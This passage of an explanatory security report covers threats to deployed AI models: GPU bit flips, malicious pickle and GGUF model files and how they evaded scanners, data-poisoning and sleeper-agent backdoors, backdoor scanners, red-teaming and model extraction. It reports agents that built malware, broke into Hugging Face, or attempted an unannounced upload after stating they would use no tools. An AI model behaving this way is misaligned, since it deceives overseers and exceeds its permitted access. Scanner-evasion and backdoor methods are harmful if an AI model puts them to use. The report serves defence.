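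Error correction is no longer enough. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to flip thousands of times more bits. The check bits can repair one wrong bit in a block of 16 bytes. If two are wrong, they can only detect the error, and the card shuts down. If three are wrong, the hardware may "correct" the data to another wrong value without detecting the error. On an A6000 with error correction on, the researchers caused about one shutdown an hour, and recovering from each can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. Nine such failures in one section of memory are enough to mark the card as defective. The researchers also used the flipped bits to gain administrator rights.

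Error correction is still worth using on most shared cards, despite its drawbacks, because it makes the attack much harder. But an organization with valuable models should not let people it distrusts run their own programs on the same card. Its monitoring team can also watch the card's count of corrected errors, since a sudden rise may indicate an attack.

### Which measures would have helped

The NSA and its partners recommend measures that bear on all of these events, but some would have helped much less than others.

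| Measure in the 2024 guidance | Open Ray and Ollama servers | Container Toolkit flaw | Flipped memory bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary protection and firewall allow lists | Keep strangers out | Little help if staff download a bad image | Little help against another user of the card |
| Authentication for the API | Stops strangers, but older Ray versions and Ollama need a proxy | No help | No help if the attacker has an account |
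| Hardened container | Limits the damage | Fails | Fails |
| Virtual machine | Limits the damage | Protects the host | Helps if it has the card to itself |
| Vendor patches and advisories | No patch for the original Ray flaw | Fix the flaw | Error correction helps but is not enough |
| Cutting all inbound connections | Stops new commands from outside | Too late once the image has run | Stops a remote attacker from reconnecting |

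Firewalls, logins and patches were ordinary IT practice long before AI, and the agencies write that security requirements for IT environments "apply to AI systems, too". An allow list, which blocks every connection except those the owner has approved, would have prevented nearly all of the attacks on open Ray servers. But the staff who install Ray or Ollama are often researchers or developers who may never have had to set up a firewall. Owners can check from outside whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet, using a free tool that Anyscale released in March 2024.

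The agencies want organizations to have a way to "disconnect all inbound connections" to an AI system in a major incident. But the Ray attackers often made the hijacked machine connect outward to their own server, and the second campaign's malware fetched updates every 15 minutes. Blocking incoming traffic would not necessarily have ended those connections. An organization also needs an allow list for outgoing traffic, so that a model server can contact only the few systems it needs. The agencies recommend allow lists but don't say that the lists should cover traffic in both directions.

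The advice on patches works well for the container flaw. The NSA and its partners ask organizations to follow notices from hardware vendors, preferably in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) format. A CSAF advisory is a file with fixed fields for the product, the affected versions and the remedy, so a program can compare it with the organization's list of installed software and raise an alert, without somebody having to read a web page as they would for an ordinary advisory. The list has to include the Container Toolkit, which is easy to miss because it is installed on the host, where a scan of the containers would not find it.

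CSAF would have helped less with Ray, because Ray's maker did not accept that there was a flaw and had no fixed version. A team that measured its security by counting missing patches would have seen nothing wrong, but it could have found the problem by checking which of its services accept commands without a login.

The guidance's wording is weakest on sandboxing. The agencies recommend running models in "hardened containers or virtual machines", as if either were enough. Even if an organization hardened its container perfectly, an attacker could still use the toolkit flaw to take over the host, because the faulty software was outside the container. A hardened container would not stop bit flipping either, since the attacker doesn't need to escape from it. And if Ray ran in one without a login, strangers could still run jobs on it and steal any passwords stored inside.

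A better rule would depend on whom the organization has to trust. If outsiders can supply container images or run their own code, each should get a separate virtual machine and, for valuable work, a separate card. If the organization builds its own images and only its staff use the server, a hardened container with patches applied promptly is a reasonable choice.

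## Malicious model files on a public repository

An attacker can also get code onto a company's servers by hiding it in a model that somebody there downloads. Firewalls and logins do little to prevent this, because the company's own staff bring the file in. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. Each contained code that would connect the victim's computer to an attacker's server and let the attacker control the computer. Hugging Face scans uploaded models for malicious code, but its scanner had not marked either one as unsafe. ReversingLabs named the technique "nullifAI".

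### Why opening a model file can run code

Both models used pickle, the programming language Python's built-in format for saving a program's data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved, and Python carries them out one by one as it reads the file. Most file formats store only data. A photograph, for example, is mainly a list of colour values, and the instructions for handling them are in the program that opens it.

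The instructions have to be powerful because a Python object can be almost anything. They can import a function from any package on the computer, call that function or change an existing object. An ordinary model file uses them to build a neural network's layers and fill in the weights. An attacker can add an instruction that calls a function that runs system commands, and Python will carry it out like any other. The attacker's code then has the same rights as the person or program that opened the file, and it runs before anyone uses the model.

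*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. Pickle spread anyway because it was convenient, and PyTorch, the main software library for building models, adopted it.

### How the files got past the scanner

Hugging Face's main pickle scanner, PickleScan, reads a file's instructions without running them. It checks the functions the file would import against a blocklist of functions known to be dangerous.

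In the two nullifAI files, the malicious instructions came first, followed soon afterwards by an error that broke the file. PickleScan checked whether a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, so a broken file produced only an error message. Python does not check validity first, so it runs the malicious code before it reaches the error. ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless test files that differed by a single byte. PickleScan flagged the intact file but not the broken one, although Python ran the test code in both.

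The attackers had compressed the models with 7z instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, which is probably why the site's scanner, PickleScan, missed them. This also made the files less dangerous, because PyTorch's normal loading command can't open 7z files. The models did not imitate a popular model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of the method.

The company reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan so it could find threats in broken files.

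### Why a list of forbidden functions misses cases

After that repair, researchers kept finding other flaws, some of which come from the blocklist itself. Python comes with a large collection of functions, and users can install many thousands of additional packages. A function that looks harmless may start another program, and the scanner will miss it until somebody adds it to the list. Checkmarx, another security company, reported several missing functions. The maintainers added them, but another bypass then turned up within Python's own built-in functions. ModelScan, a separate scanner, had the same gaps because it used the same kind of list.

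Other flaws arise when the scanner and PyTorch read the same file differently. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three flaws in PickleScan, each with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. In one, PickleScan relied on a file's extension, while PyTorch checked the contents. In another, PickleScan stopped scanning an archive if an internal checksum was wrong, while PyTorch ignored the error. The third was in PickleScan's blocklist, which matched only exact module names, so the scanner rated some dangerous parts of a forbidden module as merely suspicious. JFrog reported the flaws in June 2025, and the maintainer fixed them in September.

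Sonatype found four more flaws in 2025, including two that involved altered ZIP files. That September, Trail of Bits reported in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that it had uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face without triggering a warning. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456* describes another flaw, which affected every version of PickleScan before 1.0.4, and suggests switching to an allowlist.

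A loader with an allowlist rejects any function that nobody has approved. PyTorch has had one since 2022, the "weights-only" loader, and turned it on by default in version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues tested it on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. It blocked all the malicious ones, while ModelScan missed nine. But it also refused to load 95 of the harmless models because they needed functions outside its list, and some software libraries switch it off for this reason. The researchers' own tool, PickleBall, makes a separate allowlist for each library by analysing its source code. It also blocked all 84 malicious models, but refused only 51 harmless ones.

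### How common unsafe files are

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. They judged each model's format by its file extension and found pickle models in 44.9 percent of the repositories. About 21 percent had models only in pickle format.

In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much lower share, 9.3 percent of 10,023 repositories. They set a similar download threshold but included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, so the two figures do not show how fast pickle is disappearing. The low figure suggests that developers of new models mostly choose other formats. Even so, the researchers counted 9,544 pickle files, some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

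Opening a pickle file without checking it is unsafe, but very few of these files are malicious. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected the instructions in all 21 and found nothing malicious, either there or in 685 files that had no valid scan result. They did not inspect the 8,838 files labelled "safe" or "caution", so some of those could be malicious.

The researchers then compared scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The percentages below cover only the files each scanner could read.

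| Scanner | Files read, out of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

PickleScan's count of zero missed malicious files leaves out seven that it could not read. Its false alarms are also a serious problem when real attacks are rare. If one pickle file in a thousand is malicious, a company that scans a thousand files would get one correct alarm and about 287 false ones, and its staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

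DITTO, the researchers' own scanner, did best. It uses PyTorch's loading code to find the instructions, records what they would do without running the dangerous ones, and uses a language model to judge whether the recorded behavior looks like normal loading. Its accuracy depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and old one, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. An attacker might also hide text in a file to mislead the language model, although DITTO withstood the one preliminary test the researchers ran.

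### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file begins with a short header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The file contains no instructions, so a program that opens it only has to copy the numbers into memory. The loader also rejects a file with extra data after the last block.

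GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer, also stores data rather than loading instructions, but its loaders are less strict. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November 2026, which found five malicious GGUF models. They had been downloaded 2,428 times. The number of victims is unknown because one person may download a file several times or never run the hidden code.

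Two of the five models had a remote-control program for Windows hidden after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that GGUF loaders do not read. The program could not start by itself. Days after uploading the models, the attacker changed their chat templates, the small scripts that arrange a conversation into the text a model reads. The new template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would start the hidden program. Hugging Face had blocked all five models by 29 November, according to *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026).

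Safetensors would have kept out the hidden program but not the altered template, because models in that format have templates too, usually in a separate file. A model's folder may also contain Python code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an account JFrog found in November 2026, whose models came with code for stealing passwords. The code would run if a user allowed the loading software to run code from the repository, whatever format the weights were in. One of the models had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. An AI agent had built the malware and tested it on its own machine, so the first secrets it stole were the agent's own. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

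An organization that wants the benefit of safetensors therefore has to check the whole folder. It should leave the setting for trusting outside code switched off and delete any pickle copy of the weights, which developers often keep beside the safetensors version. If a model exists only as pickle, staff can convert it, but they should use an isolated machine because they have to open the pickle file to do so. Safetensors also can't protect against harmful behaviour trained into the weights.

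### What a hash proves

Safetensors does not show whether somebody has swapped one set of numbers for another. An organization can check for this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code. Changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

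A hash check is only as trustworthy as the hash the organization compares against. Suppose a developer publishes a model and its hash on a public site. An intruder gains edit access to the page, replaces the model with an altered one, and changes the published hash to match. A customer downloads the altered model, calculates its hash, sees that it matches the one on the page, and installs the model. The customer did the check correctly, but it proved only that the file had not changed since the intruder uploaded it.

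The customer would have noticed the swap by comparing the file's hash with one from a place the intruder could not edit, such as the developer's own website or a record of an earlier download. An attack on a repository itself is realistic. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face and stole internal credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence that the attacker had altered public models.

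The 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends hashing every release of a model and storing the hashes in a secure vault or hardware security module (HSM), away from the models. This protects an organization's own archive well, because an intruder who alters an archived model can't change the hash to match. It doesn't help if the model was already malicious when the organization downloaded it, because the stored hash will match the malicious file.

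### Signatures and the state of model signing

A digital signature also shows who vouched for a file. The developer keeps a private key secret and shares a public key with anyone who wants it. A program calculates the file's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the file and the key. The intruder in the example could replace the model and its hash but could not make a valid signature without the developer's private key.

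The customer still has to get the right public key. If the key comes from the same page as the model, the intruder can replace both. A valid signature also doesn't mean that a model is safe. The people behind nullifAI could have signed their files, and the signatures would have correctly shown that the files came from them.

Models need a special signing method because a model is usually a folder of many files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The tool hashes each file and signs the full list of hashes, so it would detect a changed chat template as well as changed weights.

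The tool also works with Sigstore, a free signing service, so developers don't have to guard a private key for years. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The customer checks that the signature came from the account it expects, such as the developer's official one. This moves some of the risk to the account, since anyone who takes it over can sign models in the developer's name.

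The tools were ready for use by 2026, but a customer can use them to confirm where a model came from only if the developer has signed it. If there is no signature, an organization can test the model and then sign its own copy. That signature doesn't prove the model's origin, but the organization can then set its servers to reject any model its security team has not approved.

### Does encrypting safetensors protect their integrity?

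*Deploying AI Systems Securely* gives a confusing example of how to confirm a file's origin and integrity: "encrypt safetensors to protect their integrity and confidentiality". Encryption hides a file's contents from anyone without the key, but it does not necessarily reveal whether somebody has changed the file.

Many encryption methods compare each bit of the file with a bit derived from the secret key, then store 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. Suppose the true bit is 0 and the key bit is 1, so the stored bit is 1. An attacker who can write to the disk changes it to 0. When the organization decrypts the file, the stored bit and the key bit differ, so the result is 1 instead of 0. The attacker has flipped a bit of the model without knowing the key, and the decryption software reports no error.

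The attacker does not see the weights but may know where they are, because the layout of a safetensors file is predictable and the original of an open-weight model is public. The attacks on GPU memory showed that flipping a single well-chosen bit can ruin a model's accuracy.

Authenticated encryption solves this problem by adding a tag, a code that the software calculates from the encrypted file and a secret key. If the file has changed, the tag no longer matches and the software refuses to decrypt it. AES-GCM is a common method of this kind. The agencies may have meant such methods, but they don't say so, and a reader could follow their example with a method that protects only confidentiality.

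Even authenticated encryption is weak evidence of a model's origin. Everyone who can decrypt the file has the key, so any of them could have made a valid tag. If the organization downloads a tampered model and then encrypts it, the tag will protect the tampered version. The advice would be clearer as two steps, first checking the developer's signature when the model arrives, then using authenticated encryption for any copy that has to stay secret.

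### Inspecting a model before it enters the network

The agencies give better advice about the steps before a model goes into use: "Do not run models right away in the enterprise environment." Staff should first inspect them in a secure development zone with scanners the organization has approved, "if and when available". Such scanners are now easy to get, but an organization that relied only on PickleScan would have missed both nullifAI models.

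The helicopter repair company could set up this zone on a separate machine with no company passwords, manuals or connection to the office network. Its contractor would download one exact version of the model, disconnect the machine from the internet and check the signature or an independently published hash. The contractor would then remove any pickle files and code that the model doesn't need, and read the chat template for unexpected instructions.

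JFrog recommends removing a model if its scan fails for any reason, a rule that would have caught the broken nullifAI files. Using two scanners helps only if they work differently, since PickleScan and ModelScan shared many gaps. Hugging Face combines pickle scanning with tools from other companies, according to *Beyond F1* (2026).

The contractor would then load the model in an isolated, disposable virtual machine and watch whether it tries to start other programs, open unrelated files or connect to the internet. The nullifAI code would have tried to contact its attacker and failed. Malicious code can wait before it acts, so a test that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model is safe. But the machine has nothing worth stealing, and any code that runs there can't spread.

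If the model passes, the contractor records its hash, signs the approved folder and copies it to an internal store. The company's server loads models only from that store. This also protects the company from later changes on the public site, such as the altered chat templates of November 2026.

### What the March 2026 supply chain guidance adds

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published advice on AI supply chains in October 2025 and released an expanded edition with seven other agencies in March 2026. The document is Australian, though some headlines credited the NSA. The centre's list of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), describes the new edition as a revision of the original publication in collaboration with "co-sealing" agencies, including the NSA. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for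 artificial intelligence* says that Canada "joined" the Australian centre. The other partners are from Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

The full text of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, published by New Zealand's NCSC, is more specific about model files than the 2024 guidance. The agencies recommend formats that contain only weights and can't run code, and safe loading settings such as PyTorch's. Their claim that these methods "rarely have significant downsides" is fair for safetensors, a weights-only format, but too optimistic for PyTorch's loader. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 15.4 percent had at least one model that the loader would refuse.

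The agencies also ask organizations to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and to require an AI bill of materials. This is a list of what went into an AI system, and can include a model's training data sources and known limits. It would help an organization quickly check whether it uses a model newly reported as malicious. As with the threat model, an organization that downloads a free model may have to write the bill of materials itself.

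The 2026 text is more open about the limits of its measures. The agencies warned that hashes and signatures verify a file only against its source and can't reveal changes made before publication. They noted that malicious model files still get past the checks on popular sharing sites, and that the effectiveness of security tools "can be hard to verify". They also warned, eight months before Düzgün found the altered GGUF files, that attackers can hide malware in a model's weights or metadata.

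The 2024 guidance is clearer about quarantine than the March 2026 edition. The 2026 edition adds a section on isolating and testing outside data, but for models the agencies say only to validate them "at the point of retrieval" and test their performance. They recommend digital signatures without naming OpenSSF's tool or explaining what to do with an unsigned model. An organization that runs downloaded models needs the 2024 guidance for the separate inspection zone and the 2026 guidance for file formats and the registry of approved versions.

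## Backdoors that ordinary testing misses

A model can come in a safe file format with a valid signature and still contain harmful behaviour, because an attacker may have trained that behaviour into the weights. Such a backdoor appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase or a certain date, and the model otherwise works normally. A scanner for malicious code can't find the backdoor because it contains no code, and no person can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights.

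The NSA and its partners rely mainly on testing. They tell organizations to "thoroughly test" modified models for robustness, accuracy and potential vulnerabilities. In their conclusion, they also call for validating every AI system before deployment. They don't say how much testing counts as thorough or what a clean result would prove. Testing works well for ordinary faults, since a model that misreads torque tables will get some torque questions wrong. A backdoor is harder to find because its maker wants the model to pass the tests.

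### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoned training data assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of it, such as 0.1 percent. On that assumption, attacking a larger model would take more poisoned documents, because larger models learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

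The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The largest was trained on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. These documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

To measure success, the researchers used perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is:

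perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that a language model gives to each token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had visibly broken down by that point.

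The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. If an attacker had to poison 0.1 percent of the training data, as previously assumed, the attack would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor. The poisoned model did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one, and it rarely reacted to phrases similar to the trigger.

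A deploying organization can check its own fine-tuning data, though not the text that a developer collected from the web. If 250 of 100,000 examples were poisoned, someone who read 1,000 at random would have a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one. The reader would still have to recognise it, which is easy if it contains gibberish and much harder if it contains subtly insecure code. To guard against poisoned data, the agencies recommend a catalogue of trusted data sources.

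The backdoor in this experiment made the model write gibberish, a simple behaviour that users would notice at once. A backdoor that makes an AI agent steal files in certain circumstances might need more poisoned documents. A model with thirteen billion weights is also small by current standards. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a polite assistant. When they trained a different model further on clean text, a backdoor that switched its language from English to German slowly weakened. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker may not need much poisoned text, but it does not show that putting a working backdoor into a finished product is easy.

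In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues had already examined whether a backdoor survives safety training. They trained models to be helpful during evaluation but harmful when a cue, such as the year stated in the prompt, suggested real use, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts. The behaviour persisted, and was more likely to persist in larger models. But they did not plant it during the first stage of training, so their result doesn't settle whether the 250-document backdoor would last.

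### What a clean test result can establish

Suppose a trigger appears in one random test input in a million. The probability that a series of n tests includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n

For 100,000 tests, this is about 9.5 percent. A team would need about three million tests for a 95 percent chance.

Real triggers can be far rarer than that. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. At a thousand per second, testing them all would take about 4,000 years. Testers can't narrow the search by trying similar phrases if the model reacts only to the exact trigger, as it did in the fine-tuning experiment.

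When a system passes every test, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of independent tests. If 10,000 tests show no failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, the system would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all. The helicopter repair company from the earlier example has only 200 test questions, so even a perfect score would leave room for a failure rate of 1.5 percent. Even with 10,000 test questions, if technicians asked 500 questions a day, the bound would still allow about one failure a week.

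This bound applies only to inputs like the ones the team tested. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every request, and the model may then fail every time. If the trigger is a date, the model can pass any number of tests before that date.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in AI agents that activates when the system date is in 2026. The agent then makes one extra call to an outside tool and sends data out. The user still gets the same answer, so a tester who reads only the answers will miss the backdoor. Testers are more likely to find it if they vary the date, the user's name and the organization's name, and record every action the model takes as well as its answers.

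### Scanning a model for a backdoor

Some researchers look for traces of a backdoor inside the model so that they don't have to guess the trigger. An organization can use these methods if it holds the model's weights, which a customer of a hosted chatbot usually doesn't.

Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to reconstruct the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produces the same output. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. All the models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

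Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models, it would clear all 13 about one time in 18. This matters most to a company that scans many models, because false alarms could far outnumber correct ones, as they do with pickle scanners.

Missed backdoors matter more to a company that wants to deploy a single model. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model has a backdoor. If the scanner misses 12 percent of backdoors, a clean scan reduces that chance to about 0.12 percent. This reduction applies only to backdoors like those in the test. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. It may also miss triggers that depend on context.

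Other methods look for different traces:

- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a statistic calculated from the weights alone, without running the model. Its top-ranked candidate was part of the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in two small models. When Khilar trained eight models to evade the method, the trigger lost its place at the top of the overall ranking.
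- *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to find phrases close to a trigger. For a model that misbehaved after a deployment marker, the method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give a human investigator a good place to start.
- Linear probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it runs. In experiments with sleeper-agent models, they ranked a case of imminent misbehaviour above a normal case more than 99 percent of the time. An organization could use a probe to stop a harmful answer without ever learning the trigger.

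Researchers planted the backdoors in all of these experiments, so they knew what a correct result looked like. A real attacker can try the published scanners on a model before releasing it and keep adjusting the backdoor until the scanners find nothing. Scanning is still worth adding to the inspection of a downloaded model because it makes crude backdoors harder to use, but a clean scan is only weak evidence that a capable attacker hasn't planted one.

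### Red-teaming, penetration tests and audits

In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, people or programs look for inputs that make a model fail. At the helicopter company, a red team might ask about an aircraft that doesn't exist, or try to persuade the model to give a torque figure without a page reference. Red-teaming finds common weaknesses much faster than random questions do, but it may miss a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because the red team has to guess the phrase.

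Penetration testers try to break into the whole system. They might find that the inference server accepts requests without a login, or that a technician's account can open another aircraft's manuals. But they could take over the server without learning anything about hidden behaviour in the model.

Auditors compare the system and its records with a set of requirements, so an audit can't replace testing. They might check whether the hash of the running model matches the approved version, whether former employees still have accounts, and whether anyone ran the tests that the security policy requires.

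The NSA and its partners recommend adversarial testing after a model changes. They also want outside experts to audit and penetration-test AI systems that are ready to deploy, because an organization's own staff may overlook weaknesses. To support this advice, the agencies cite *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024) by Feffer and others, which is quite sceptical of red-teaming.

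Feffer and colleagues reviewed real red-teaming exercises and the research literature, and found little agreement about what red-teaming means. The exercises often had a vague purpose, and some tested a bare model while others tested a complete product. Teams also differed in their members, resources and methods, and in what happened to their findings. The researchers accept that red-teaming can be valuable, but argue that treating it as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theater, meaning measures that look reassuring without making anyone much safer.

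These doubts matter to a deploying organization because a supplier can truthfully say that it "red-teamed" a model after an afternoon of casual questions. The customer should ask which version was tested, what access and how much time the team had, which attacks it tried, and what the supplier did about the failures. The agencies do not mention these doubts or suggest such questions.

### Re-evaluation and rollback

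A test result applies only to the version tested. New weights can change any of a model's behaviour, whether or not the developer meant to change it. The agencies therefore ask for a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before an organization switches to a new version. A sensible team would do the same after compressing the model or changing its chat template, because either can alter the answers. The team would also add every failure it finds to its permanent tests, so that it notices if an old fault returns.

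If a new version causes trouble anyway, the agencies want the organization to be able to "quickly revert to the last known good state", which is called rollback. The organization keeps the earlier weights, settings and software together so that a program can restore them within minutes. The agencies suggest automating rollback and keeping a person involved as a failsafe.

Suppose the helicopter company installs a new model in March and discovers in June that it gives a wrong torque figure for one type of aircraft. Rollback stops further wrong answers but doesn't correct repairs already made with the wrong figure. The company has to use its record of which manual pages the system showed for each repair to find the affected helicopters, then inspect them.

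Rollback also can't recover data the model has already sent out or undo changes it has made in other systems. A stolen password keeps working until somebody changes it. If the trouble came from a doctored document in the search index, the older model will read it too. And an older version may bring back security flaws that the update fixed.

A backdoor in the original open-weight model is a more serious problem, because every version the company has fine-tuned from it may have the same backdoor. That includes the "last known good" version, which is only the last one in which nobody had found a fault. The company then needs to switch to a different model, which can take much longer than a rollback. DoorDash told congressional investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

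### Chinese models and the question of origin

DoorDash gave that estimate to an investigation of US companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their findings on 20 November 2026. They compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove it. The chairmen also warn that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

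The chairmen have a good point about traceability. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone where it came from. The company behind the coding tool Cursor built its own model, Composer 2, on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Cisco's researchers have also warned that a country-of-origin label can hide the models from which a product descends, as Townsend (2026) reports in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*

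But ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor in any model, wherever it comes from. An analysis in War on the Rocks describes the difficulty of auditing AI software as a problem with the technology, not with China. The 250-document experiment supports this view because American developers also train on text from the public web, so an attacker could try to poison their models without the developer's help.

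A model's origin can still be a reason for caution. A government with influence over a developer has an opportunity to plant a backdoor that an outside attacker lacks, and a weapons maker may reasonably refuse a risk that a restaurant would accept. But that opportunity is not evidence that anyone has planted one. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), citing Rest of World, reports that as of August 2026 nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model. China, in turn, alleged in July 2026 that an Anthropic coding tool had a backdoor that could send users' locations to the company, according to CNA's *China warns of 'security backdoor' in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). That allegation concerned the tool's software, not a model's weights.

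Two findings from October 2026 are closer to direct evidence about Chinese models. Cohere, a Canadian competitor of Alibaba, was testing Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a security task. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than one call in 100,000 and that a rerun of the same prompt was normal. At that rate, 10,000 test calls would have had less than a 10 percent chance of revealing it.

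Cohere said it could not tell whether the attempted upload was deliberate, and outside researchers thought a quirk of training was more likely. The security company Check Point later replayed the moment 64 times and found that the destinations varied, as Wes (2026) recounts in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. A planted backdoor would be more likely to send data to one fixed place, although the variation doesn't rule one out. The model did attempt the upload, but nobody has shown a trigger that reliably causes it.

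The other finding comes from Luria (2026), *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, which reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19 percent more likely to produce a hackable app for a "US defense contractor" than for a Chinese one. Luria's company, Hirundo, offers a modified version of the model without this gap, so it has an interest in the result. The named customer acts something like a trigger, but a modest difference in averages could also be an unintended result of associations in the training data. Stronger evidence of a backdoor would be a specific trigger that reliably causes a harmful action and that other researchers can reproduce. Even then, proving intent would probably take evidence about how the developer trained the model.

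A defence supplier has reason to care about weaker code whatever the cause. It can give a model the same programming tasks under its own name and a neutral one, then compare the flaws. A gap of this size is easy to miss. If half of the apps for the neutral customer were hackable, the supplier would need about 430 apps under each name for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 19 percent increase. A simpler precaution is to leave the customer's name out of the prompt and check all generated code for flaws before using it.

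The House committees acknowledge that running a Chinese model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. But the weights stay the same, and an agent with open internet access could still attempt an upload like the one Cohere saw. An allow list for outgoing connections would block such an upload whether it came from a backdoor or a mistake.

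## Copying a model through its API

Anyone who can send questions to a model learns a little about it from each answer, without breaking into the system. Enough answers can reveal part of the model's weights or let a rival reproduce its abilities. Researchers call this model extraction.

The NSA and its partners recommend two defences against it. APIs should return "only the minimal data required for the task", and operators should watch for attempts to extract data from the model or collect its answers in bulk ("aggregate inference responses"). Returning less data worked well against an attack on OpenAI's models in 2024, but it is much less useful against distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on the answers.

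### How scores reveal a model's last layer

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it first turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden vector. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed table of weights, the output matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to choose that token. In symbols,

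scores = W × h

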